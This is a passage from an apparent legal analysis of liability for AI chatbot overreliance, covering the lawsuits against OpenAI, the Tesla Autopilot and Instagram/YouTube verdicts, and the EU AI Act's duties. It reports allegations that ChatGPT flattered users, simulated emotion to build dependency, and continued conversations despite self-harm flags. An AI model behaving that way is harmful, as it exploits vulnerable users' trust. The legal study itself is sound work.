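Memory alone adds 1 flagged user and the new weights alone add 2, but together they add 7. The other 4 come from the combination, so nobody can assign them to either layer. If two companies had supplied the two parts, each could argue that its own part did little harm. OpenAI can't make that argument, because it chose the combination. This is probably the most important legal effect of controlling both layers.

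A company's A/B tests may have measured only how long people stayed and whether they liked the answers. The results could still show that the company knew a feature increased use, but they would not show that it hurt anyone unless someone went back and counted the flags.

Internal warnings are evidence that a company knew of a risk, often regardless of whether the risk came from the model or the interface. The Raines allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to launch a day before a Google event, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. If they can prove this, it would support a claim that OpenAI released the whole product carelessly, but it would not show that more testing would have saved Adam.

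OpenAI holds nearly all of this material. Families may be able to recover chats from a phone or an account, but they can't see system prompts or test results. Claimants other than the user may not even have the chats. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers the chat logs of an ex-boyfriend she accused of stalking her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

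States can demand documents before they sue. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had received a subpoena from several states investigating the safety of ChatGPT's users. New York and California lead the investigation, which also covers user engagement and safeguards, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. Private plaintiffs rely on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand the other's records. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that a defendant may have to disclose its design decisions and internal testing even if it wins on the law.

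### The coordinated California proceeding

On 3 February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court placed twelve California suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, in a single proceeding called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431 (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). Unlike a class action, coordination lets each family keep its own claim while one judge manages the shared disputes over evidence and law.

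The lawyers who asked for coordination argued that the original eight cases involved the same version of the same product. They blamed the same features in each, including persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and flattery. These similarities help with questions such as whether ChatGPT is a product or what OpenAI knew before launch, but they help less with causation, because each person had a different history and different conversations.

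OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines and another claimant, First County Bank, opposed it. The order paused all twelve suits, including the Raines', which was the oldest, and allowed no new discovery motions or challenges to the pleadings until a coordination judge took over. The families who sued first have to wait, but the documents they obtain may help those who sued later.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count four private suits filed in San Francisco on 14 October, including the Habib family's, which the lawyers expect to join the proceeding.

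No reported ruling has decided whether ChatGPT is a product or whether any of its features was defective. In April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. The ruling concerned which court should hear the dispute. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that he found too little overlap with a related state case to justify waiting for it. OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

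### The states' deception claims

State governments have taken a different approach, which avoids most of the difficulty of deciding whether the model or the interface caused the harm. Florida was the first state to sue, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and Altman of deceptive and unfair practices and of creating a public nuisance. It contrasts how OpenAI advertised ChatGPT with how ChatGPT behaved.

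PPC Land reports that Florida cites a promotion that assured parents of "always-on teen safety protections". Other advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a large farm or manage someone's healthcare, and Florida alleges that these ads did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The state counters these claims with a study in which AI chatbots made errors in about 45 percent of answers about world events.

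That percentage covers several chatbots, so it does not measure ChatGPT's own reliability. OpenAI can also point to the app's notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, though people learn to overlook small permanent notices. Florida also objects to Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", but a court might treat that as ordinary sales talk. Florida has a better target in the claim of "always-on" protections, because a court can check whether it was true.

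On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states share lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, while its products did harm. They also accuse it of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and they treat flattery and simulated emotion as evidence that it was trying to build dependency. California sued in November, also over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

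In its reply to the eight states, OpenAI said it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls. Those protections may help show that its recent statements are true, but they do less to support statements it made before introducing them.

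A deception claim rests on the difference between what a company told consumers and what they got, so whoever brings it need not identify the layer that failed. Suppose a company promises parents an alert whenever a teenager shows signs of acute distress, and no alert arrives. The model may have missed the signs, the alert software may have crashed, or a designer may have hidden the alert on a settings page. In all three cases, the parents got less than the company promised. The same would be true if another company had trained the model, as with Snapchat's My AI, because the company that made the promise vouched for the whole product.

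Such a claim covers only what the company promised. A company that advertised a dangerous chatbot without saying anything about its safety would be harder to sue this way, though it might still face a claim for unfairness or for hiding a known risk.

The distinction between the layers matters again when a court orders a remedy. An order to "make ChatGPT safe" would be too vague to enforce, so a judge needs to know which part OpenAI should change. The Raines ask the court to make OpenAI end conversations about self-harm automatically, display safety warnings and verify users' ages. OpenAI could do all of that in the product layer without retraining the model.

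## How juries divided fault over Autopilot and social media feeds

No reported verdict has yet assigned percentages of fault for a chatbot's design, but juries have done so for two other kinds of product that people allegedly trusted or used too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided the fault for a fatal crash between Tesla and a driver who was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury divided the fault for a young woman's mental health problems between Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube.

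### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot combined cruise control, which kept a safe distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The cruise control would not exceed 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee overrode it with the accelerator and reached 62 mph while Autosteer kept steering. Then he dropped his phone, and as he reached down for it the car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died and he was seriously injured.

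Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the largely undisputed facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm about them. McGee told police that he had looked down and run the sign. He accepted that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that watching the road was his job, but he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. People can know a system's official limits and still count on it to do better, so his admission does not rule out overreliance.

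### Monitoring, roads and marketing

McGee settled with the victims separately, which left Tesla as the only defendant. Bloom dismissed the claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation before trial, as Claims Journal reported. The jury had to decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

The plaintiffs' best evidence concerned driver monitoring. The car measured attention by detecting whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, and a driver who ignored too many warnings got a "strikeout" and lost the use of Autopilot. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and turned Autopilot back on. On his last drive he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company did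 not significantly restrict his use of the feature. The plaintiffs argued that a camera watching the driver's face would have worked better than a sensor on the wheel.

They also argued that Tesla should have used geofencing to block Autopilot on roads like this one. Tesla had written in the owner's manual that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers switch it on elsewhere. Tesla replied that the driver decides when to use this type of system, which is the standard engineering view. But the car already limited its cruise control to 45 mph away from highways, which suggests the software could tell the roads apart. Bloom let the warning claim go ahead partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks in a manual they had to read on the car's touchscreen.

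The marketing evidence was more colourful, but its link to McGee was weaker. Tesla had released a video stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. Nobody could show that McGee had seen or heard either statement, though he had probably watched a video of people driving Teslas with their hands off the wheel. The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings had no data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused people. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought the car could drive itself. A car maker can't safely ignore even this small minority, because each mistaken driver endangers everyone nearby.

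A final complaint was that the car did not brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. Geofencing, monitoring and warnings resemble a chatbot's product layer, because Tesla could have changed them without changing how the software steered. Automatic braking depends more on how the car interprets what its sensors detect, so it is closer to a chatbot's model.

Causation was hard to prove for all of them. Another of the plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore, conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, as other drivers had at the same junction. The causal argument was strongest for monitoring. Cummings thought the stricter rules Tesla adopted in a later recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because McGee would probably have been suspended from Autopilot by then.

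### How 33 percent became $243 million

The jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) puts the full award to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, and Tesla's court filings give $70 million for Angulo. Each defendant pays

compensation owed = total loss × the defendant's share of the fault

| | Total loss | Tesla's 33 percent |
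|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Both | $129 million | $42.57 million |

Under Florida's rule on shared fault, Tesla does not owe the remaining $86.43 million, whereas EU product law can make one company liable for the whole loss. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to $242.57 million. Because punitive damages are not reduced to match the defendant's share of the fault, Tesla owed nearly twice the entire loss despite bearing a third of the blame.

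Tesla could be liable with only 33 percent of the fault because the jurors decided causation separately from the percentages. The plaintiffs first had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash. The jurors then divided the blame, for which there is no formula. If the crash required both an inattentive driver and a car that allowed his inattention, each was fully a cause, because removing either would have prevented it. McGee's 67 percent therefore means roughly that the jurors thought his conduct was twice as bad as Tesla's, not that he caused two-thirds of the crash.

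The outcome also depended on who got hurt. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most states, a driver with 67 percent of the fault would recover nothing, while California would only reduce the driver's compensation. If McGee had been the one injured and had lost $10 million, he would have received $3.3 million under California's rule. That rule helps people suing OpenAI in California, since the person a chatbot harms is usually its user.

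### Tesla's appeal

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) called McGee the sole cause of the crash and argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it. Bloom denied the motion in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The case was still pending there in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

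The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues for reversal in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). Under Florida law, a design is judged by what was technically possible when the product was made, and the Chamber argues that ordinary buyers in 2019 did not expect geofencing, camera monitoring or braking for objects outside the lane. It adds that extra braking could be dangerous, since a car that stops for an imaginary hazard may be hit from behind. The Chamber also warns that companies will add fewer safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for leaving out others.

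Tesla's argument about the limits of 2019 technology is good for braking but weaker for the other two features, because General Motors' Super Cruise already had a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped highways. Tesla claims that no comparable car had all three features, but the plaintiffs didn't need all three if one would have kept McGee's eyes on the road.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of fault. Tesla argues that Florida law caps them at three times the compensation it owes, or $127.71 million, and that the US Constitution caps them at the amount of that compensation, $42.57 million. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least apply the threefold cap.

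### The December 2023 recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, had been examining Autopilot for years before the trial. It concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and that the system was easy to turn on and had strong control of the car, which encouraged drivers to trust it. The agency also considered the name "Autopilot" misleading and noted that competitors used more cautious words such as "assist".

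Tesla responded in December 2023 with a voluntary recall of about two million cars, carried out through a software update. The update made the alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention, and suspended the use of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It did not restrict Autopilot to the roads Tesla had designed it for.

NHTSA soon opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and that drivers could easily reverse it. In a letter that Bloom cites, the agency reported 20 crashes since the recall, 14 of which involved front-end collisions or drivers who had switched off the system by accident.

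Those 20 crashes show that the update did not end the problem, but not whether it helped. To find out, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile before and after the update, ideally among drivers like McGee. An alert that works in the first week may also lose its effect, as Anthropic found with its permission requests. The recall also matters for accountability because NHTSA treated the inattention of the drivers in these crashes as partly a fault in the car.

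### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, was 20 at the time of the verdict. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and testified that an addiction to social media had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers argued that the companies had designed features to hook children, including autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll, a feed that loads more posts for as long as someone keeps scrolling (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*).

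Meta blamed Kaley's troubled home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Under California's "substantial factor" test, other causes did not rule out liability. YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media, and that she had watched its short videos, YouTube Shorts, for about a minute a day on average. But the company launched Shorts when she was about 14, and the figure leaves out the ordinary videos she had been watching since she was six.

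After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found that both companies were negligent and had failed to warn of a danger they knew about. Only nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each point, and two consistently sided with the companies. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages.

| | Share of fault | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
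| Meta | 70% | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| YouTube | 30% | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |

The $6 million is negligible for both companies, but this was a test case for thousands of similar suits. TikTok and Snap were also defendants but settled before trial.

On 9 June 2026, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied the companies' requests to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial. Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube followed six days later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Not all claims over the same designs have succeeded. In November a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

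### Why the plaintiffs blamed the design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a stranger posts a defamatory claim on Facebook, the victim can sue the stranger but generally not Meta. A plaintiff who claims that Instagram showed her harmful posts is likely to lose because other users wrote them. She has a better chance if she blames something Meta built itself.

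Kuhl accepted this distinction with some limits. Her pretrial ruling separated features closely tied to publishing, which Section 230 might protect, from others such as the timing of notifications, according to The Fashion Law's *Design on Trial*. She repeatedly told the jurors not to consider the content Kaley had seen. In June she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content" on it, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026).

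Meta argues that Kaley was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. This is partly right, since people wouldn't scroll for hours without the content. But the same posts could do less harm on a page that ended after 20 of them. The argument that design caused the harm is much harder to sustain against a recommendation algorithm, because choosing which posts to show people is close to what a publisher does.

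In the separate federal litigation, Meta tried to appeal before trial, arguing that Section 230 protected it from being sued at all. The Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that the law is a defence to liability and does not give immunity from lawsuits, so Meta had to wait for a final judgment to appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026). The digital rights group EFF objects that the three judges ignored a 2008 decision by the full court, which held that the law also spares websites "costly and protracted legal battles". This matters most to small sites, which may remove lawful posts or settle weak claims because they can't afford a trial.

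Section 230 probably protects chatbot companies less than social media companies, because a company whose model writes an answer can hardly say that someone else provided it, although this is less clear for a search summary assembled from other people's websites. People harmed by a chatbot therefore have less need than Kaley had to keep content out of their case. They still have a reason to focus on design, because companies can raise a free speech defence, as Character.AI did.

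### The Meta settlement

On 26 August 2026, less than ten days into a trial in a case brought by four states, Meta settled with more than 50 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion, with $12 billion guaranteed. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and claims by individuals and school districts can continue.

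The changes for teenagers address the interface features that the lawsuits had challenged. Meta must limit teenagers' access and notifications at night, restrict their daily time on its apps, and prompt them to take breaks. It must hide like counts and turn off autoplay by default, and offer a chronological feed that does not use their personal data to choose posts. Within a year, Meta must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy.

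The list omits infinite scroll, perhaps the best-known feature in the Los Angeles trial. The chronological feed is optional, and Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, that few people change their default settings. Some of the strictest limits apply only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent obligations. Meta must then extend the night-time block and tighten the daily limit, and it will owe more money.

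An independent auditor with access to Meta's internal data will check the company's compliance. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but Meta does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. The auditor's reports will apparently be confidential, so parents and researchers may not learn whether the changes reduced harm. After the Autopilot recall, by contrast, outsiders could read some of the regulator's doubts.

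Critics argue that the states have obtained by agreement what the First Amendment would have stopped them from imposing by law or court order. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that the requirement to restrict minors' access to sexual content could lead to censorship of material about LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health. She also expects the age checks to make Meta collect more data about everyone. Because Meta consented, it is unclear whether affected users can challenge the deal in court.

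This objection is stronger against some terms than others. Limiting what teenagers may read, or when they may talk to their friends, restricts speech directly, whereas turning off autoplay leaves every video available and the viewer only has to press a button. Ruane herself called the autoplay and notification changes reasonable in isolation, though even they can get in the way of a teenager who needs flexibility. The states suing OpenAI could seek similar changes to ChatGPT, and a settlement would again leave the constitutional limits undecided.

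### Dividing fault for a chatbot

McGee's 67 percent share of the fault rested on duties that a chatbot user doesn't have. He had to obey traffic laws, watch the road and protect strangers from his car. Someone who believes a wrong answer about their own headache breaks no law and usually endangers nobody else. A doctor or lawyer who relies on a chatbot at work is more like McGee, because they owe duties to patients or clients. A jury would probably assign ordinary users, especially children, a much smaller share. The Los Angeles jury's percentages left no share for Kaley or her family.

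The Autopilot strikeouts are a better comparison for chatbots. Tesla had a record of one driver repeatedly misusing Autopilot and let him continue. The Raines make a similar allegation about the 377 messages that OpenAI's software flagged for self-harm. A company with such a record has difficulty arguing that the misuse was unforeseeable. But Tesla could switch off Autopilot and leave the driver with an ordinary car, whereas cutting off a person in crisis may itself be dangerous.

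The K.G.M. verdict applies most directly to chatbot features that work the same way whatever the model writes, such as late-night notifications that prompt users to return. It is less useful against flattery or a chatbot's claim to be human, because these are part of the text itself, and a jury could not assess them if a judge told it to ignore the content.

Neither jury had to divide fault between a model supplier and an application builder. Tesla designed the driving software, the warnings and the car. Meta and YouTube each controlled a complete product, so the 70/30 split divides fault between two companies whose separate products harmed the same person. It doesn't show how to divide responsibility between a company that trained a model and another that removed the model's caveats.

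The division also depends on whom the jury is asked to consider. The Miami jury assigned most of the fault to McGee, who had settled and was not a defendant, while the Los Angeles percentages included no share for TikTok or Snap, which had also settled. If the patient in the symptom app example lost $1 million and sued only Company B in Florida, Company B could ask the jury to assign part of the fault to Company A, the model developer, as Tesla did with McGee. If the jury assigned Company A 25 percent, the patient could not collect that $250,000 from Company B and would have needed to sue Company A as well.

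## Provider and deployer duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties that companies must meet whether or not anyone has been hurt, whereas the juries in the Tesla and social media cases divided fault after people had been hurt. The Act applies directly in every EU country, and it covers foreign companies if they sell their systems in the EU or if people there use the output. Companies that break the rules can be fined, but injured people have to seek compensation under separate liability law.

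### What applies now and what has been postponed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Its biggest effect was to delay the strict duties for "high-risk" systems, because technical standards were late, as were the national authorities meant to check compliance.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
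| Information that model developers owe to builders (Article 53) | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency for chatbots and generated content (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of generated content by systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
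| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) |

Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with Article 53.

When the high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027, systems already on the market will stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A company could therefore launch a badly designed tool in November 2027 and go on selling it. It would also have a reason not to fix the interface, since a redesign could make all the duties apply.

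The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applies to all AI systems. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must "take measures to support" that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. The duty covers only staff and others who operate a system on the company's behalf, so it never required teaching customers or patients.

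### Providers and deployers

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current definitions. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

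In the symptom app example, Company A is the provider of a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build on. Company B is the provider of the app, which is an AI system. Clinic C is a deployer, and the patient is neither a provider nor a deployer. Because the interface is part of the system, duties concerning the interface fall mainly on Company B. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is the provider of both the model and the system. For Snapchat's My AI, OpenAI provides the model and Snap provides the system.

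The name on a product can matter more than who designed it in deciding who the provider is. If Clinic C commissioned an app from a software firm and offered it under the clinic's own name, the clinic would be the provider, even if the firm had designed every screen.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose partly by what the provider says in advertisements and sales materials, as well as in the instructions. Company B could not safely write "for general information only" in its manual while advertising the app as a way to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first.

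An AI system can fall into the high-risk category in two ways. It can have a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or the triage of emergency patients. It can also be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if that product needs an independent safety assessment, as some medical software does. Most general chatbots, companion apps and search summaries meet neither condition, however many people rely on them.

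### How a deployer can become a provider

Under Article 25, another company takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does any of three things:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market (the companies can divide the duties differently by contract);
- substantially modifies a high-risk system;
- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

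An interface change can be a substantial modification. The definition covers any change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. Suppose a clinic buys a triage system that warns nurses when symptoms are ambiguous, then switches the warning off to save time. The weights are the same, but if the system no longer meets the human oversight rules without the warning, the clinic has become its provider.

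A change of purpose is probably easier to make by accident. If Clinic C started using Company B's general health app to rank emergency patients, it would become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the software. Company B would no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would have to help the clinic comply. The Omnibus specifies that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

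Company B can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its app into a high-risk system. This is fair if the company means it and checks that customers comply. But the exception depends on what the company specified, so a company that knows its customers ignore the restriction might still qualify.

### Telling people they are dealing with AI

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It contains four duties, which it divides between providers and deployers.

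| Duty | Who owes it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are interacting with AI | Provider | The fact is obvious |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it | Provider | Help with standard editing, or output that doesn't substantially alter the input |
| Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | Deployer | None for ordinary businesses |
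| Label deepfakes, and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Text that a person has properly reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for |

There are also exceptions for law enforcement, and a lighter labelling rule for deepfakes in art and satire.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads these duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

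In the symptom app example, Company B must build a notice into the app telling patients they are dealing with AI, so that they see it whichever clinic they come through. The duty covers only AI systems, and the Commission excludes simple rule-based replies. If Air Canada's chatbot was a script of that kind, Article 50 would not have applied to it.

Providers can choose the form of the notice. The Commission suggests a label near the text box, a first message from the chatbot, or a spoken statement at the start of a call. It considers some common practices insufficient on their own, such as a line in the terms of use, a vague word like "assistant", or a general statement that a website uses AI. A notice hidden under layers of menus also fails, because Article 50 requires clear and distinguishable information.

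People must get the notice by their first interaction, and the Commission expects it at least once at the start of each session. One prominent notice is usually enough, but periodic reminders are "likely to be necessary" in riskier settings, including health advice, companion apps and chatbots that children use. The chatbot must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks. The Commission warns that too many notices can cause banner blindness, but it does not say how often to repeat them. A reminder every few minutes could easily lose its effect, as Anthropic's permission requests did.

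The Act requires no notice if the use of AI would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", as quoted in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. The European Commission would allow the exception only where "almost no doubt" remains. Its examples of systems that qualify include a coding assistant for professional developers and a diagnostic tool that only trained health professionals use. A provider can't rely on the exception if the public, including children or elderly people, can use the system. Company B could therefore leave the notice out of a version for trained clinicians, but not out of the one for patients.

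The marking duty helps people trace generated content, usually through hidden data in a file, which a patient reading an answer on a phone would not see. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies can show that they meet the marking and labelling duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission and the member states' AI Board have judged adequate. Companies that don't sign may get more requests for information. The code does not cover the chatbot notice, so companies have to work out their own approach to that duty from the guidelines.

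### Why the notice says little about reliability

The European Commission says the chatbot notice is meant partly to avoid overreliance and to help people adjust how much they trust the output. The notice seems unlikely to do much of either. Suppose one health chatbot is wrong 2 percent of the time and another 20 percent. If both display "You are interacting with an AI system", a user who sees only that notice has no reason to trust one more than the other.

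The notice doesn't help within a single conversation either, because it is the same above right and wrong answers. At best it makes people more cautious about all answers, including the right ones. The chatbot users in Bean's medical trial knew what they were using but still struggled to pick out the chatbot's good suggestions.

The notice is better suited to correcting the belief that a chatbot is a person, which Garcia alleged her son held. People can rely too much on an AI system because they misunderstand what it is or because they overestimate how often it is right, and the notice addresses only the first mistake.

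Google's AI Overviews probably count as interactive systems, since the Commission says that one question and one reply are enough. If so, Article 50 would prevent Google from using a "Show more" button to hide the fact that AI wrote a health summary, but not from using one to hide the advice to see a doctor.

### Instructions, oversight and automation bias

Articles 13, 14 and 26 deal most directly with overreliance. They cover only high-risk systems, so companies don't have to follow them until December 2027 at the earliest.

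Under Article 13, a provider must give deployers instructions that state how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate, which foreseeable misuses could endanger people, and how to interpret its output. The chatbot notice leaves out much of this information. But the instructions go to the clinic, and Article 13 does not require the clinic to pass the accuracy figures on to patients.

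According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The provider can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or both.

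Article 26 requires a clinic that deploys a high-risk system to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The clinic must also monitor the system, stop using it if it appears dangerous, and report serious incidents. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, which could help an injured patient prove what the system displayed.

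Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how Article 14 handles automation bias. They argue that interfaces and workplaces can both cause it, and that a duty aimed at providers does not adequately address either cause. They also question whether the law should require awareness of the bias at all, when it could regulate the risk itself. A regulator would find it hard to prove whether a nurse was "aware" of a bias.

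An interface could give an overseer every power listed in Article 14 and still not lead to careful oversight. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security incidents were no more careful than those who did not. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, although they could have rejected every one.

The article can also be read more strictly. It requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could test this by planting wrong recommendations among real ones and counting how many the nurses catch. The same test could help divide responsibility. If nurses miss the errors in a quiet room with plenty of time, the interface is probably at fault. If they catch the errors there but miss them on a ward where each nurse handles 30 cases an hour, the clinic's staffing is a more likely cause. The Act does not prescribe such a test, but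 forthcoming technical standards could include one.

Article 14 also concerns people assigned to oversee the system, and a patient using a symptom app alone at home is not one of them. The high-risk rules protect patients more indirectly, through Article 9, which requires the provider to assess and reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that a patient will trust a wrong answer.

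### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 already applies to every AI system, high-risk or not. It bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

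A regulator can therefore act before anyone is injured, without proving that the company intended harm. It is harder to show that the technique itself is purposefully manipulative or deceptive, which the ban also requires. The ban might apply if internal messages showed that Company B chose the green tick to make patients think someone had checked the answer, but probably not if its designers just thought the tick looked friendly. Most interfaces that encourage overreliance are probably closer to the second case, because a company can produce one by removing clutter and testing which version people like.

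A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a deceptive technique. It therefore better fits a companion chatbot that keeps a lonely 13-year-old talking through the night, although a regulator would have to show that the product exploited the child's age and wasn't simply popular with children.

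The ban on sexual material that took effect on 2 December 2026 is more explicit about design. Under the EU amendments, a provider is responsible if it intends its system to produce the banned material, or if the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make that result foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers list safeguards ranging from cleaning the training data to filtering the output. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material.

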